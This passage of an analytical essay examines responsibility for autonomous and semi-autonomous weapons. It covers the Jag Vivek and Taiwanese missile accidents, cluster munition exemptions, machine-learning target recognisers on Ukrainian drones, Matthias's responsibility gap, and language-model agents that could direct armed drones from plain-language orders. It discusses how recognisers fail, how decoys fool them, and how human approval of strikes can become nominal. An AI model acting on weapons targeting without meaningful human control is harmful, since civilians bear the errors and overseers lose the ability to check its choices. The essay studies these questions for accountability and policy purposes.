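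The second ship, the Indian freighter *Jag Vivek*, had no part in any war. On 12 December 1988, she was passing through the area of an exercise off Hawaii on her way to Singapore when an American F/A-18 launched an unarmed practice Harpoon at an old hulk. The missile hit the freighter's upper structure near the radio room, and the impact killed a 36-year-old crewman. The navy said the missile had been fired close enough to the freighter's path for the seeker to "guide on it instead of the original target", according to Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988).

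The navy and the freighter's captain disagreed about who was at fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) reports the navy's claim that the ship was in restricted waters and had "diverted" the missile. The navy had issued a warning four days earlier, and a spokesman said it was standard practice to check the area for ships before firing. The captain said he had followed a course given to him by the missile range, which told him 40 minutes before the impact that he was clear. The pilot could not settle the dispute because he had launched from too far away to see either ship. The American government apologised, and the navy opened an inquiry.

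The word "diverted" is odd, since the freighter had only reflected radar waves. But neither side blamed the missile. The navy blamed the captain, who it said had sailed where he should not have been, and the captain blamed the people running the range.

In the third case, nobody had picked a real target. On the morning of 1 July 2016, the crew of a Taiwanese corvette was preparing for an inspection while docked at a naval base in Kaohsiung. The ship carried Hsiung Feng III missiles, which fly faster than sound and find ships with their own seekers. The fullest account is the *彈劾案文*, an impeachment text from the Control Yuan, the Taiwanese body that investigates officials.

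Two of the ship's four missile positions were connected to test sets, which cannot launch anything, and the other two held live missiles. A missile can fire only if someone has fitted a connector that carries the launch signal. The safety rules posted at the console forbade fitting connectors during a test unless the crew was sure it meant to fire. The maintenance instructions allowed connectors on live missiles only under strict supervision, but the crew fitted them at all four positions. A chief petty officer checked the circuits in combat mode, told a junior petty officer to enter two simulated targets, and left the room for between five and seven minutes. The junior petty officer rehearsed the launch sequence alone. He didn't notice that the screen showed two live missiles, and at 8.15 one of them took off. He pressed a button to cancel the procedure, but it had no effect on a missile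 already in the air.

The missile flew for about two minutes to the point he had entered, near the Penghu islands. There it "automatically searched for a target", as the Taipei Times puts it in a report of the court's findings, and hit a fishing boat. The strike killed the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injured three others on board, including his son. The missile had homed in on the boat "just as it is designed to do", according to The War Zone's *Fishing Boat Hit by Accidentally Fired Taiwanese Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile*.

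Many people took the blame. Focus Taiwan reported that the navy punished seven officers that same day, including its commander. In 2017, a court convicted three men of causing death by negligence. It sentenced the junior petty officer to 18 months in prison, his supervisor to two years, and the lieutenant who handed over the connectors to 14 months. An appeal court upheld two of the sentences and reduced the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *Officer receives reduced sentence in accidental missile launch appeal* (2018). The Control Yuan impeached nine officers, including an examiner and the ship's captain, who had been at a meeting ashore. Crew members had testified that they fitted connectors to live missiles at inspections three years in a row and that this examiner never corrected them. After the impeachment, the navy said in a statement released by Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense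 (2018) that its commander and "all levels" had admitted the mistake.

The Control Yuan's investigation report, *調查報告*, lists the questions that prompted the inquiry, which were whether sailors could start the firing procedure at will, how the missile got past every safeguard, and whether the crew had trained properly. None was about why the seeker took a fishing boat for a target. The remedy also addressed the launch. Chen, in *MND explains cause of missile incident*, quotes an admiral's promise to redesign the missile system "to prevent accidental launches", which would not help a seeker tell a fishing boat from a warship.

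In all three cases, everyone who assigned blame treated the missile merely as a weapon. This was reasonable because the seekers had worked as designed. Anyone who fires an anti-ship missile into an area with one ship in it can expect the missile to hit that ship, whether it is a destroyer or a trawler. The Taiwanese case is especially good evidence that a machine can pick the victim without creating a responsibility gap. Nobody had selected the fishing boat or intended to fire at anything, yet the court easily identified people who should have prevented the death.

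These cases offer less guidance on a seeker that is hard to predict. The court could treat the search at the end of the flight as simply a consequence of the launch, because nothing about it was surprising. If the missile had been built to recognise and avoid fishing boats but had failed to recognise this one, the investigators would also have had to question its designers and testers. The sailors would still have been negligent, but they could have said they had a reason to expect the missile to spare civilians.

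### A chosen ship, a chosen group, a searched area

The weapons described so far are meant to attack a ship that someone has chosen, but others leave more of the choice to the machine. The American CBU-105 is a bomb that steers itself to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small explosive devices, called skeets, over them. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to search for an armoured vehicle and fires at the one it finds. The crew might pick a column of tanks on a road, but the skeets select which tanks to hit. According to Work, one bomb can cover an area of about 460 by 150 metres, and American forces used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq "with devastating effect".

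The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, could search a much larger area. The crew still fired it at a ship that someone had detected, but from so far away that the ship could move a long way before the missile arrived. If the missile found nothing at the expected position, it flew a search pattern over the whole area the ship could have reached. A flight of 400 kilometres at 880 kilometres an hour takes about 27 minutes, by which time a ship doing 30 knots could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 2,000 square kilometres. For the Harpoon shot described earlier, the same calculation gives about 80 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the flight time, so a missile that takes twice as long to arrive must search four times as much sea and is much more likely to come across somebody else's ship. The navy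 never used the anti-ship Tomahawk in combat and has since retired it.

A crew can launch Israel's Harpy from the ground before anyone has detected a target, sending it towards an area where enemy air-defence radars might be. It circles there for hours and dives into a transmitter when it detects a radar signal that matches a stored list. By contrast, a pilot normally launches an ordinary anti-radar missile at a known radar, and it arrives within minutes. The United States worked on a weapon similar to Harpy, called Tacit Rainbow, but cancelled it in 1991 (Majumdar 2014, *The Legal and Moral Problems of Autonomous Strike Aircraft*). Israel has sold Harpy to several countries, including China.

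Harpy's target profile is quite good, because few civilian devices transmit like a military air-defence radar. But the profile includes nothing about what is next to the radar. If a battery has parked beside a block of flats, somebody has to judge whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, and Harpy can't. Its operator would have to make that judgement for every place in the area where a radar might appear during the next few hours.

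The Captor mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, waits for a target instead of searching for one. It is a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep-sea floor. Its sonar listens for submarines and ignores surface ships. When it detects a submarine that sounds hostile, it releases the torpedo, which homes in by itself. Work considers the risk of a mistake "extremely low", since there are no civilian objects underwater and friendly submarines would know where the mines were. This is mostly convincing, though a neutral country would not have been told where the mines were, and its submarines' safety would have depended entirely on how well Captor could recognise their sound.

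After the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed a small flying weapon called LOCAAS to hunt for mobile missile launchers. It could fly about 110 kilometres, search some 160 square kilometres, and attack on its own anything that matched its library of target shapes. Newer weapons do this matching with neural networks trained on images. LOCAAS passed its tests, but according to Work, the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if the search area or flight time grew. A radio link to an operator could have reduced the risk, but it would have cost more and the enemy could have jammed it.

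### What "semi-autonomous" means

The DoD classes homing missiles as semi-autonomous, and it classes the CBU-105 the same way because the crew selects the group of vehicles beforehand. Work distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person chooses before activating them, from autonomous weapons, which select their own targets after a person activates them. He classes the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, LOCAAS and Captor as autonomous, although the DoD's directive doesn't cover Captor because it is a mine.

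The Harpoon that hit the *Jag Vivek* was semi-autonomous by Work's account, because the pilot had chosen the hulk as the target before launching. No operator had selected the *Jag Vivek*, but the directive would not reclassify the missile for this reason, since it requires only procedures that make such a mistake unlikely. "Semi-autonomous" therefore describes what people intended and how carefully they prepared, and a missile can keep the label even when it hits the wrong ship.

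Heather Roff, who led a survey of autonomy in existing weapons, ran into a similar difficulty. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* quotes her definition of homing as a weapon's ability to direct itself "to follow an identified target". The missile that followed the freighter doesn't clearly fit this definition, because the target someone had identified was the hulk.

It is also hard to say where the label should stop applying. Crews fire both Harpoon and Tomahawk anti-ship missiles at a ship that someone has detected, and both missiles then have to search for it. The Tomahawk may search 25 times the area, which is a big practical difference, but no particular search area separates a chosen target from an unchosen one. Choosing a group raises a different problem. If a lorry full of refugees has joined a column of tanks, an operator who selects the column has in a sense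 selected the lorry too, perhaps without knowing it is there.

Even when an operator selects the target, the choice may depend on a machine. Majumdar points out that the pilot of a modern fighter, attacking an aircraft too distant to see, relies entirely on the plane's computers to label it hostile or friendly. The pilot decides, but mostly based on what the computer reports.

Work argues convincingly that a person should not have to approve every hit. The 40 skeets strike within seconds of their release, so approving each hit would require 40 operators, each watching one skeet. Commanders who found that impossible might go back to unguided weapons, which could be much worse for civilians. Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than a kilometre from their aim points. Work would instead hold people responsible for the whole sequence they start, including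 any uncertainty about how it will end.

That is roughly how people assigned blame in 1988 and 2016, and it defends these weapons better than the label does. Work's claim that they have been "safe" for eight decades is too generous, since an American one killed a sailor on the *Jag Vivek*. But the label does point to something important. If a missile will search a small area for a short time, its users can find out what is there before they fire. The larger the area and the longer the search, the less they can know. Calling a missile "semi-autonomous" reduces this gradual loss of knowledge to a yes-or-no question about whether a human selected the target.

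### When a treaty favoured target detection

Under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in Dublin in May 2008, a weapon's ability to find its own target counts in its favour. The convention bans bombs and shells that scatter explosive submunitions (bomblets) over a wide area. Older bomblets explode wherever they land, whatever is there. Many fail to explode and lie in fields for years until someone disturbs them, which in effect makes them victim-activated, like mines.

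Under Article 2, however, a munition does not count as a cluster munition if it meets five conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object"
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature as a backup

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell is the usual example. It releases two submunitions, which come down slowly by parachute, spinning so that their sensors scan the ground. If a submunition detects an armoured vehicle, it fires a metal slug down into it. Otherwise it destroys itself. Each of the CBU-105's skeets also looks for a vehicle, but the bomb carries 40 of them, so parties to the convention, which the United States has not joined, may not have it.

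This exemption is better evidence for the argument from precedent than Phalanx. The states that negotiated it were writing a humanitarian ban, and many of them had also banned anti-personnel mines. They exempted these submunitions knowing that each would select its own target, which might be a crewed vehicle. If they had thought it wrong in itself for a machine to make that selection, they would hardly have made it a condition of the exemption.

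But the exemption opens with its purpose, which is "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The negotiators were comparing these weapons with bomblets that hit whatever was beneath them, and by that standard almost any sensor is an improvement. They also required a limit on the number of submunitions, which keeps the attack small, and the last two conditions deal with submunitions left unexploded on the ground. In addition, a person chooses where to fire the shell, and the submunitions search a small area for less than a minute. The exemption is therefore a weak precedent for a drone that hunts for vehicles across a whole district for an afternoon.

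Critics reply that a sensor can detect a target without distinguishing whether it is a lawful one. The treaty uses the term "target object" and does not require the sensor to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one. A sensor that responds to heat and vehicle shape may respond to a bus, a tractor, or a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. The exemption also depends on what the submunition is designed to do, and sets no limit on how often it may fail. Human Rights Watch investigated strikes with CBU-105s in Yemen from 2015 onwards and found skeets that had not exploded or had never separated from their canisters, although the weapon's makers had promised very few duds.

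The evidence from Yemen shows that such sensors and safety features can fail in war, but it concerns a weapon that the treaty does not exempt. The point about buses is stronger and also applies to the exempted shells. Whoever fires one still has to know that the vehicles under it are military, because the submunition cannot tell them from civilian ones. If civilian traffic is mixed in with the tanks, a sensor that reliably finds vehicles may increase the danger to civilians, since an unguided bomblet would probably not hit a bus.

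## Weapons that recognise targets by machine learning

A sensor that responds only to heat and rough shape may lead a weapon to a bus instead of a tank. Engineers can reduce this risk by training software on thousands of pictures of both. This produces a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules its makers wrote. Ukraine and Russia both put such software in small attack drones. Because the software does one narrow job, unlike a general-purpose model, these drones are a good case for studying what learning alone changes.

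### A target profile that nobody wrote

A camera image reaches the software as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. A neural network multiplies these numbers by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through more layers that do the same. The last layer gives a score for each kind of object, perhaps 0.9 for "tank" and 0.05 for "bus".

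The weights usually start out random, so the first scores are useless. During training, the program compares its scores for each picture with the correct label and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of pictures, it usually gives tanks high "tank" scores, even in pictures it wasn't trained on. An engineer then sets a threshold, such as 0.8, above which the weapon treats an object as a tank. Raising the threshold makes the weapon less likely to mistake a bus for a tank, but more likely to miss real tanks.

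The threshold is the only part of this target profile that somebody wrote down. The rest is learned and spread across all the network's weights, and usually no single weight represents a turret or a gun barrel. By contrast, anyone can look up the load that sets off an anti-tank mine, and a Harpoon's designers know whether its seeker picks the first echo or the largest. *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) points out that a trained network contains no list of what it has learned. Its makers can test it on pictures, but they can't inspect it to find out what information it holds or lacks. Matthias explains that engineers accept this because a network can learn to make distinctions that its trainers can't state as a rule.

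The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman, quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes the software as comparing camera images with examples uploaded earlier. This is a fair simplification, but a typical network keeps only the weights it learned from those examples, so after a mistaken strike investigators could not simply look up which example the victim had resembled.

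ZIR, a Ukrainian kit the size of a bar of soap that fits many kinds of drone, includes one such recogniser. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), from the think tank CSIS, reports that it can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air-defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. These categories are much finer than a mine's target profile, but they describe only kinds of object. Legality also depends on what an object is being used for, and a minivan full of soldiers looks the same from the air as one full of children.

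### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that such a weapon has attacked people comes from Libya. In 2020, the Tripoli government's forces were driving back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations panel of experts (2021) wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, which circles until it has a target and then dives into it. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator.

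The passage attributes the attacks to remotely piloted combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It describes what the Kargu-2 could do without a link to an operator, but it doesn't identify an occasion when the weapon did so or attribute any death to it. The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, and its sources for this part of the report included confidential military contacts, published analyses and social media commentary. News outlets nevertheless took the passage to mean that a machine might have attacked people on its own for the first time.

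Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor (2021) that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya several times, but denied that AI had been allowed to select and hit targets. The manufacturer, STM, also denied it, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Both had reason to, since the panel had just accused Turkey of breaking the embargo. But STM had described the drone as using machine learning to classify objects and to "select and engage targets", according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*. The evidence shows that the weapon was in Libya and that its maker advertised this ability, but not that anyone used that ability.

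### Drones that finish an attack in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is far better, but most of it concerns an easier task, because most of the drones there with learned software track targets that a person has already identified. Lundgren and Wood argue that a machine that does this is "much less fraught" than one that finds the target itself.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on warehouses near the village of Borysivka, where a surveillance drone had found signs of a Russian drone team. Two ordinary drones had failed to hit them because Russian jammers cut their radio links. A pilot called Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He and his navigator checked the camera image against a map, agreed on a building, and locked the drone on to it. The Bumblebee lost its link on the way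 down but kept adjusting its course and hit an outside wall. It is unclear whether anyone was hurt.

The Bumblebee did nearly the same job as a homing missile, because people chose the building and the software only had to follow it. A Ukrainian module called Underdog, which attaches to other makers' drones, does this with what its designers call pixel lock. The pilot places a cursor over an object on the screen and approves the attack, and the module steers the drone towards that part of the image. In a test that the Times reporter watched, a drone repeatedly chased a moving car until the pilot took back control. When the pilot turned the drone around, the cursor briefly marked the van he was sitting in as a possible target.

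These weapons are spreading quickly. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year. By the end of 2025, Underdog's manufacturer alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules. According to a manufacturer's pamphlet, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025, and pilots reported thousands more after that. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) puts the price of one mass-produced guidance module at $50 to $100. Drones under full human control were still far more common at the end of 2025 and caused most battlefield wounds. Russia is developing similar weapons. Its Tyuvik drone strikes by itself after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

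CSIS estimates that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. That would reduce the average number of drones a crew needs for one hit from between five and ten to fewer than one and a half, which fits the reports CSIS collected of one or two drones achieving what previously took eight or nine. DroneXL (2026) gives a similar hit rate, over 70%, for Schmidt's drones.

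These rates come largely from people who make or use the drones, and CSIS adds that crews often count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough. Technicians told the Times that the AI drones are brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. That can be true even if the reported rates are right, because a skilled pilot with a clear signal may well outperform the software, but no pilot can steer a drone whose link is jammed. More importantly, a hit rate measures only whether the drone reached the object it was following, so destroying a farmer's van would count as a success if the pilot had locked on to it.

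### Drones that search

Some drones also look for the target. The Times describes software from the Ukrainian company X-Drone that lets a drone search for, identify and hit a stationary object, such as an oil-storage tank, without a pilot. CSIS reports that ZIR's operators can upload a mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone, although CSIS concluded overall in March 2025 that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield.

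By May 2026, analysts were describing searches on a much larger scale. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them on to military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). The drone's software had been trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. If crews use the Hornet this way, it meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. But Brown is an outside expert, and his account leaves open whether an operator with a working link still approves each strike.

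The recogniser's mistakes matter much more when the weapon searches for its own targets. Suppose the software correctly labels 95% of military trucks, but also labels 5% of civilian trucks as military. On a road near the front with 20 military trucks and four civilian ones, it would on average pick out 19 military trucks and 0.2 civilian ones. On a busier road with 20 military trucks and 400 civilian ones, the same error rates would lead it to pick out 19 military trucks and 20 civilian ones, so more than half of its targets would be civilian. A pilot who locks on to a truck after watching soldiers load it with shells avoids most of this problem, because the pilot has already identified the truck.

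*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that autonomy is old and that the urgent change is the use of machine learning in a wider range of settings than earlier, more bounded systems were used in. The truck calculation supports the concern about settings. It gives less support to the further claim that this is a "categorically new phase" of warfare, because the older anti-ship missiles also became more dangerous to bystanders as their search areas grew.

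### Two kinds of unpredictability

People often call both mines and AI weapons unpredictable, but for different reasons. An engineer who buries an anti-tank mine in a road can list everything that might set it off, but doesn't know which vehicle will reach it first. He can still estimate the odds. If ten army trucks and 30 civilian vehicles use the road each day, and each is equally likely to reach the mine first, there is a three in four chance that the first victim will be civilian. He can lower that chance by closing the road to civilians.

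A learned recogniser can also fail in ways that its makers did not foresee. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium where participants discussed an imagined enemy that put tyres on its tanks, after which the other side's sensors no longer recognised them. Suppose the network was trained only on pictures of tanks without tyres and came to rely on the outline of the hull. The tyres break up that outline, and the score drops from 0.95 to 0.4, well below the threshold, although a person would still recognise the tank. Even if the network had answered correctly on 98% of 10,000 test pictures, that result would not show how it handles tyres if none of the pictures included them.

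In the symposium's example, the tank escapes and no civilian is hurt, but the same weakness can also endanger civilians. A tractor towing a long irrigation pipe might score above the threshold for "artillery" because nobody had included one in the training data. The makers know that the weapon would probably mistake some civilian object for a target in this way, but they can't tell which one by reading the weights.

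Older weapons sometimes surprised people too. Phalanx fired at a falling target drone, and Patriot's computer classified a British bomber as a missile. But people had written the rules these weapons followed, so engineers could explain each case, and they could narrow Patriot's criteria knowing what the change would do. To correct a learned recogniser, engineers usually add pictures of the tractor, retrain the network and test it. The tests may show that it now handles that tractor, but they don't show what else it still gets wrong.

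CSIS says AI can recognise targets despite decoys and camouflage that fool people, but it also lists decoys among the main problems for automatic target recognition. This is probably because the software can handle tricks similar to those in its training data but is much less reliable against new ones. It may therefore make fewer mistakes overall than a tired soldier, which would benefit civilians, but still make some that no soldier would. Those mistakes are harder for a commander to guard against, because experience of how people go wrong is little help in predicting them.

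### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn cause harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He began with the usual view that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. The operating manual of an ordinary machine determines who has control, because it describes how the machine will behave. Someone who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. If a defect makes the machine behave differently, the manufacturer is responsible.

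A machine that changes its own rules while operating does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that records what different kinds of ground look like and how hard they were to cross, then uses these records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias argued that neither person had enough control to deserve blame, so society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

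The argument is weakest on what people need to foresee to be responsible. A commander can be to blame for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. If he sends the recogniser from the earlier calculation down the busy road, he can't predict which civilian trucks it will hit, but he can expect it to hit about 20. Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind in a footnote because a good average doesn't rule out errors. That is true, but a commander who knows the average can still be reckless. Matthias himself allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers.

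He also treated moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which hides one way of dealing with the gap. The law can make someone pay for harm without proof of fault, as many countries do with the keepers of dangerous animals. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accept that a learning robot's behaviour can't be fully predicted, and ask how policies for assigning responsibility should allow for this. A state could agree to compensate every civilian whom its drones hit by mistake. This would help the victims, but it wouldn't show that anyone deserved blame.

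The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias's claim more broadly, as the view that holding people responsible becomes less reasonable as computers become more complex and people have less direct control over them. That version has little to do with learning and would already cover Aegis and Patriot. But investigators of those shootdowns did not have much difficulty finding people who could have acted differently.

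In the remaining case, the makers tested the recogniser thoroughly and the commander kept the weapon away from towns, but it still struck the tractor. It is fair to call this an accident, since everyone was careful. Matthias agreed that if a remotely controlled rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He worried that such cases would multiply as machines took on more work, and in war each one might kill someone.

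It is also harder to establish that everyone was careful. One company may train the recogniser on public footage, another may build the drone, and a soldier may learn to use it in anything from 30 minutes to a day. The Taiwanese court that dealt with the missile launched by mistake could draw on rules about when sailors may connect a live missile. For a learned recogniser, somebody first has to decide how much testing is enough, which pictures to test it on, and what the soldier must be told about its failures. Until armies set such standards, each person involved can plausibly say that somebody else should have prevented the mistake. That problem is serious but people can fix it, whereas Matthias thought the gap followed from the way the machines work. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing it means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

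### Training before use and learning in the field

Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while they operate, but a recogniser such as ZIR's normally learns beforehand. Engineers train the network, fix its weights and load a copy onto each drone. A drone that explodes on impact can't learn much from its own strike, although CSIS writes that machine learning lets systems learn from each operation. Engineers improve the system by using new footage to train the next version. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft and missiles by sound, works in a similar way. When a new type of drone appears, the team spends about a week collecting recordings to train the software, then updates every station remotely.

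Testers can examine the same version of a weapon that soldiers will use only if its weights stay fixed in the field. Matthias explained that some systems learn by trial and error while in use, so they have to make errors to improve. In his example, a lift adapts to traffic in an office building, and an error makes an executive miss a meeting. If a weapon learned to recognise targets this way, some of its trials would be attacks.

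Lundgren and Wood claim that a weapon able to learn in real time and alter its own program almost certainly could not pass the tests that armed forces must carry out before using it. Soldiers would end up using a different version from the one approved in the review that Article 36 requires. They add that such a weapon could be unpredictable enough to be indiscriminate by nature, which would breach Article 51 of the same protocol. They suggest defining these weapons precisely so that states can ban them in advance. The UN's negotiating text also includes a clause on real-time learning.

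Their claim is convincing for a weapon that relearns what counts as a target, but not for every kind of change. At one point they extend it to any weapon that can change its own internal states, which would make Phalanx illegal, since its computer revises its aim throughout a burst. A drone might also learn to correct for a worn motor, within limits reviewers had tested, without changing what it attacks. Some legal scholars have proposed repeating the review after a learning weapon enters service. That could work for small, slow changes, but is unlikely to work for a recogniser that might change several times during one flight.

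If states banned weapons from learning in the field, much of the objection to learned weapons would no longer apply, because a fixed recogniser can be tested. The remaining objection is that test conditions may not resemble those where soldiers use it, and how much this matters varies from case to case. A fixed recogniser that looks for warships on an empty sea may be easier to justify than one that looks for trucks near a market.

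The Lieber Institute notes that armies may need to change a weapon's software within hours when an enemy finds a new disguise, and asks at what point such changes need a new legal review. Underdog was already on its fifth version by the summer of 2025. Training a network to recognise tanks covered in tyres changes weights that may also affect how it scores buses and tractors, so testing the new version only on tanks could miss a new danger to civilians. If an army skips the wider tests to save time, whoever approves the update is approving a weapon with an unknown error rate.

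## General-purpose AI models in weapons

Software that recognises tanks does one job, and people still have to set where the weapon searches and what it attacks. With a general-purpose AI model, they could give those instructions in an ordinary sentence. Such a model is trained on data and can do many kinds of task, including some its makers never planned for. The best known are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. Engineers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions.

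By itself, a language model only produces text. To let it act, programmers connect it to software functions called tools. For example, they might specify that a line containing a drone's number and a map reference sends that drone to that place. Separate software finds such lines in the model's output, carries them out and returns the results to the model, perhaps as a camera image. The model then produces the next step, and the cycle can repeat many times without human involvement. Engineers call a model that works this way an agent, whether or not it acts for reasons of its own.

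### One order for a mine, a missile and a model

Suppose a commander wants to keep the enemy off a bridge overnight and gives the order "Stop vehicles from crossing the bridge until dawn."

An engineer could carry out the order by laying anti-vehicle mines. By the time she leaves, she has decided that "stop" means blow up, that "vehicle" means anything heavy enough to set off a mine, and that only this stretch of road is dangerous. Which vehicle arrives, and when, is still undetermined. A mine will destroy an ambulance as readily as a tank, and unless it has a timer, it will still be live after dawn.

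A missile crew would decide separately whether to fire at each vehicle a lookout reports. If the crew fires at a truck, the only thing left open is which object the missile's seeker will find near the bridge. The crew has to decide again when the next vehicle comes, and if it is a bus, they can let it pass.

Now suppose the commander types the same sentence into a system in which a general-purpose model directs several armed drones, a surveillance drone and a loudspeaker. The sentence doesn't specify whether a bicycle, an ambulance or one of the commander's own trucks counts as a vehicle. "Stop" could mean destroying every vehicle, destroying the first one so that its wreck blocks the road, bringing down the bridge, or broadcasting a warning. If the enemy starts ferrying trucks across the river a kilometre upstream, the order may or may not cover that. The model's output will settle these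 questions, including any the commander never thought of, unless it is a question to the commander or a refusal.

| | Anti-vehicle mine | Homing missile | Model directing armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a target? | Anything heavy enough | The vehicle the crew picked, or another that the seeker finds | Open, unless the order or other software settles it |
| By what means? | The mine's explosion | The missile's explosion | Any tool someone has connected |
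| Where? | Where the engineer buried it | The area the seeker searches | Anywhere the drones can reach, unless someone sets a limit |
| For how long? | Until it expires or someone clears it | Minutes | Until dawn, if the model applies the order correctly |
| Can anything hold the attack back? | Not once a vehicle drives over the mine | The crew, before launch | The model may ask or refuse, and a person may be able to intervene |

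Armies normally give an order like this to a junior officer, who fills the gaps from training, the rules of engagement and common sense. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing would probably fill most of them sensibly too, and might well let the ambulance through. But the commander can't list in advance how the model will fill the gaps, whereas the engineer knows exactly how crude her mine is and can plan around it, for instance by closing the road to civilians.

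### Advice, tasking and release

General-purpose models can be used in an attack in several ways, and news reports often don't distinguish between them. A model may advise on targets while a person decides whether to attack. It may send armed drones to locations or assign them tasks while a person still approves each strike. Or its output may lead directly to an attack that no person has approved.

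The evidence is strongest for advisory uses, broadly defined. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses in American national security agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war later that year, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

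These accounts don't establish whether Claude proposed particular targets in either operation. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that humans made the final decisions, but this is reassuring only if they had time to check. An officer who must approve 100 suggested targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each. Patriot crews also made the final decisions in 2003, but they trusted incorrect information from their computer.

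The clearest evidence on tasking is a competition in January 2026, in which the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, quoted in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), wanted commanders to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The order about the bridge takes this form, but it gives few constraints.

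OpenAI joined the Pentagon's drone swarm contest through two defence companies. Its technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would have no part in targeting or weapons integration, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Google won a place but withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators have run live tests of the entries, that the contest was still running in November, and that the Pentagon plans to publish results only when it ends. The contest shows that the Pentagon wants models to assign tasks to fleets that may include armed drones, but not that a model has done so in combat.

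None of the uses described here is a documented case of a general-purpose model attacking someone without human approval. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was "not publicly known" to be using any frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, in an autonomous weapon. That finding covers only the United States, and it can't rule out a secret programme or anything fielded since.

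### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has had a version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these prohibitions led to a public fight with the department.

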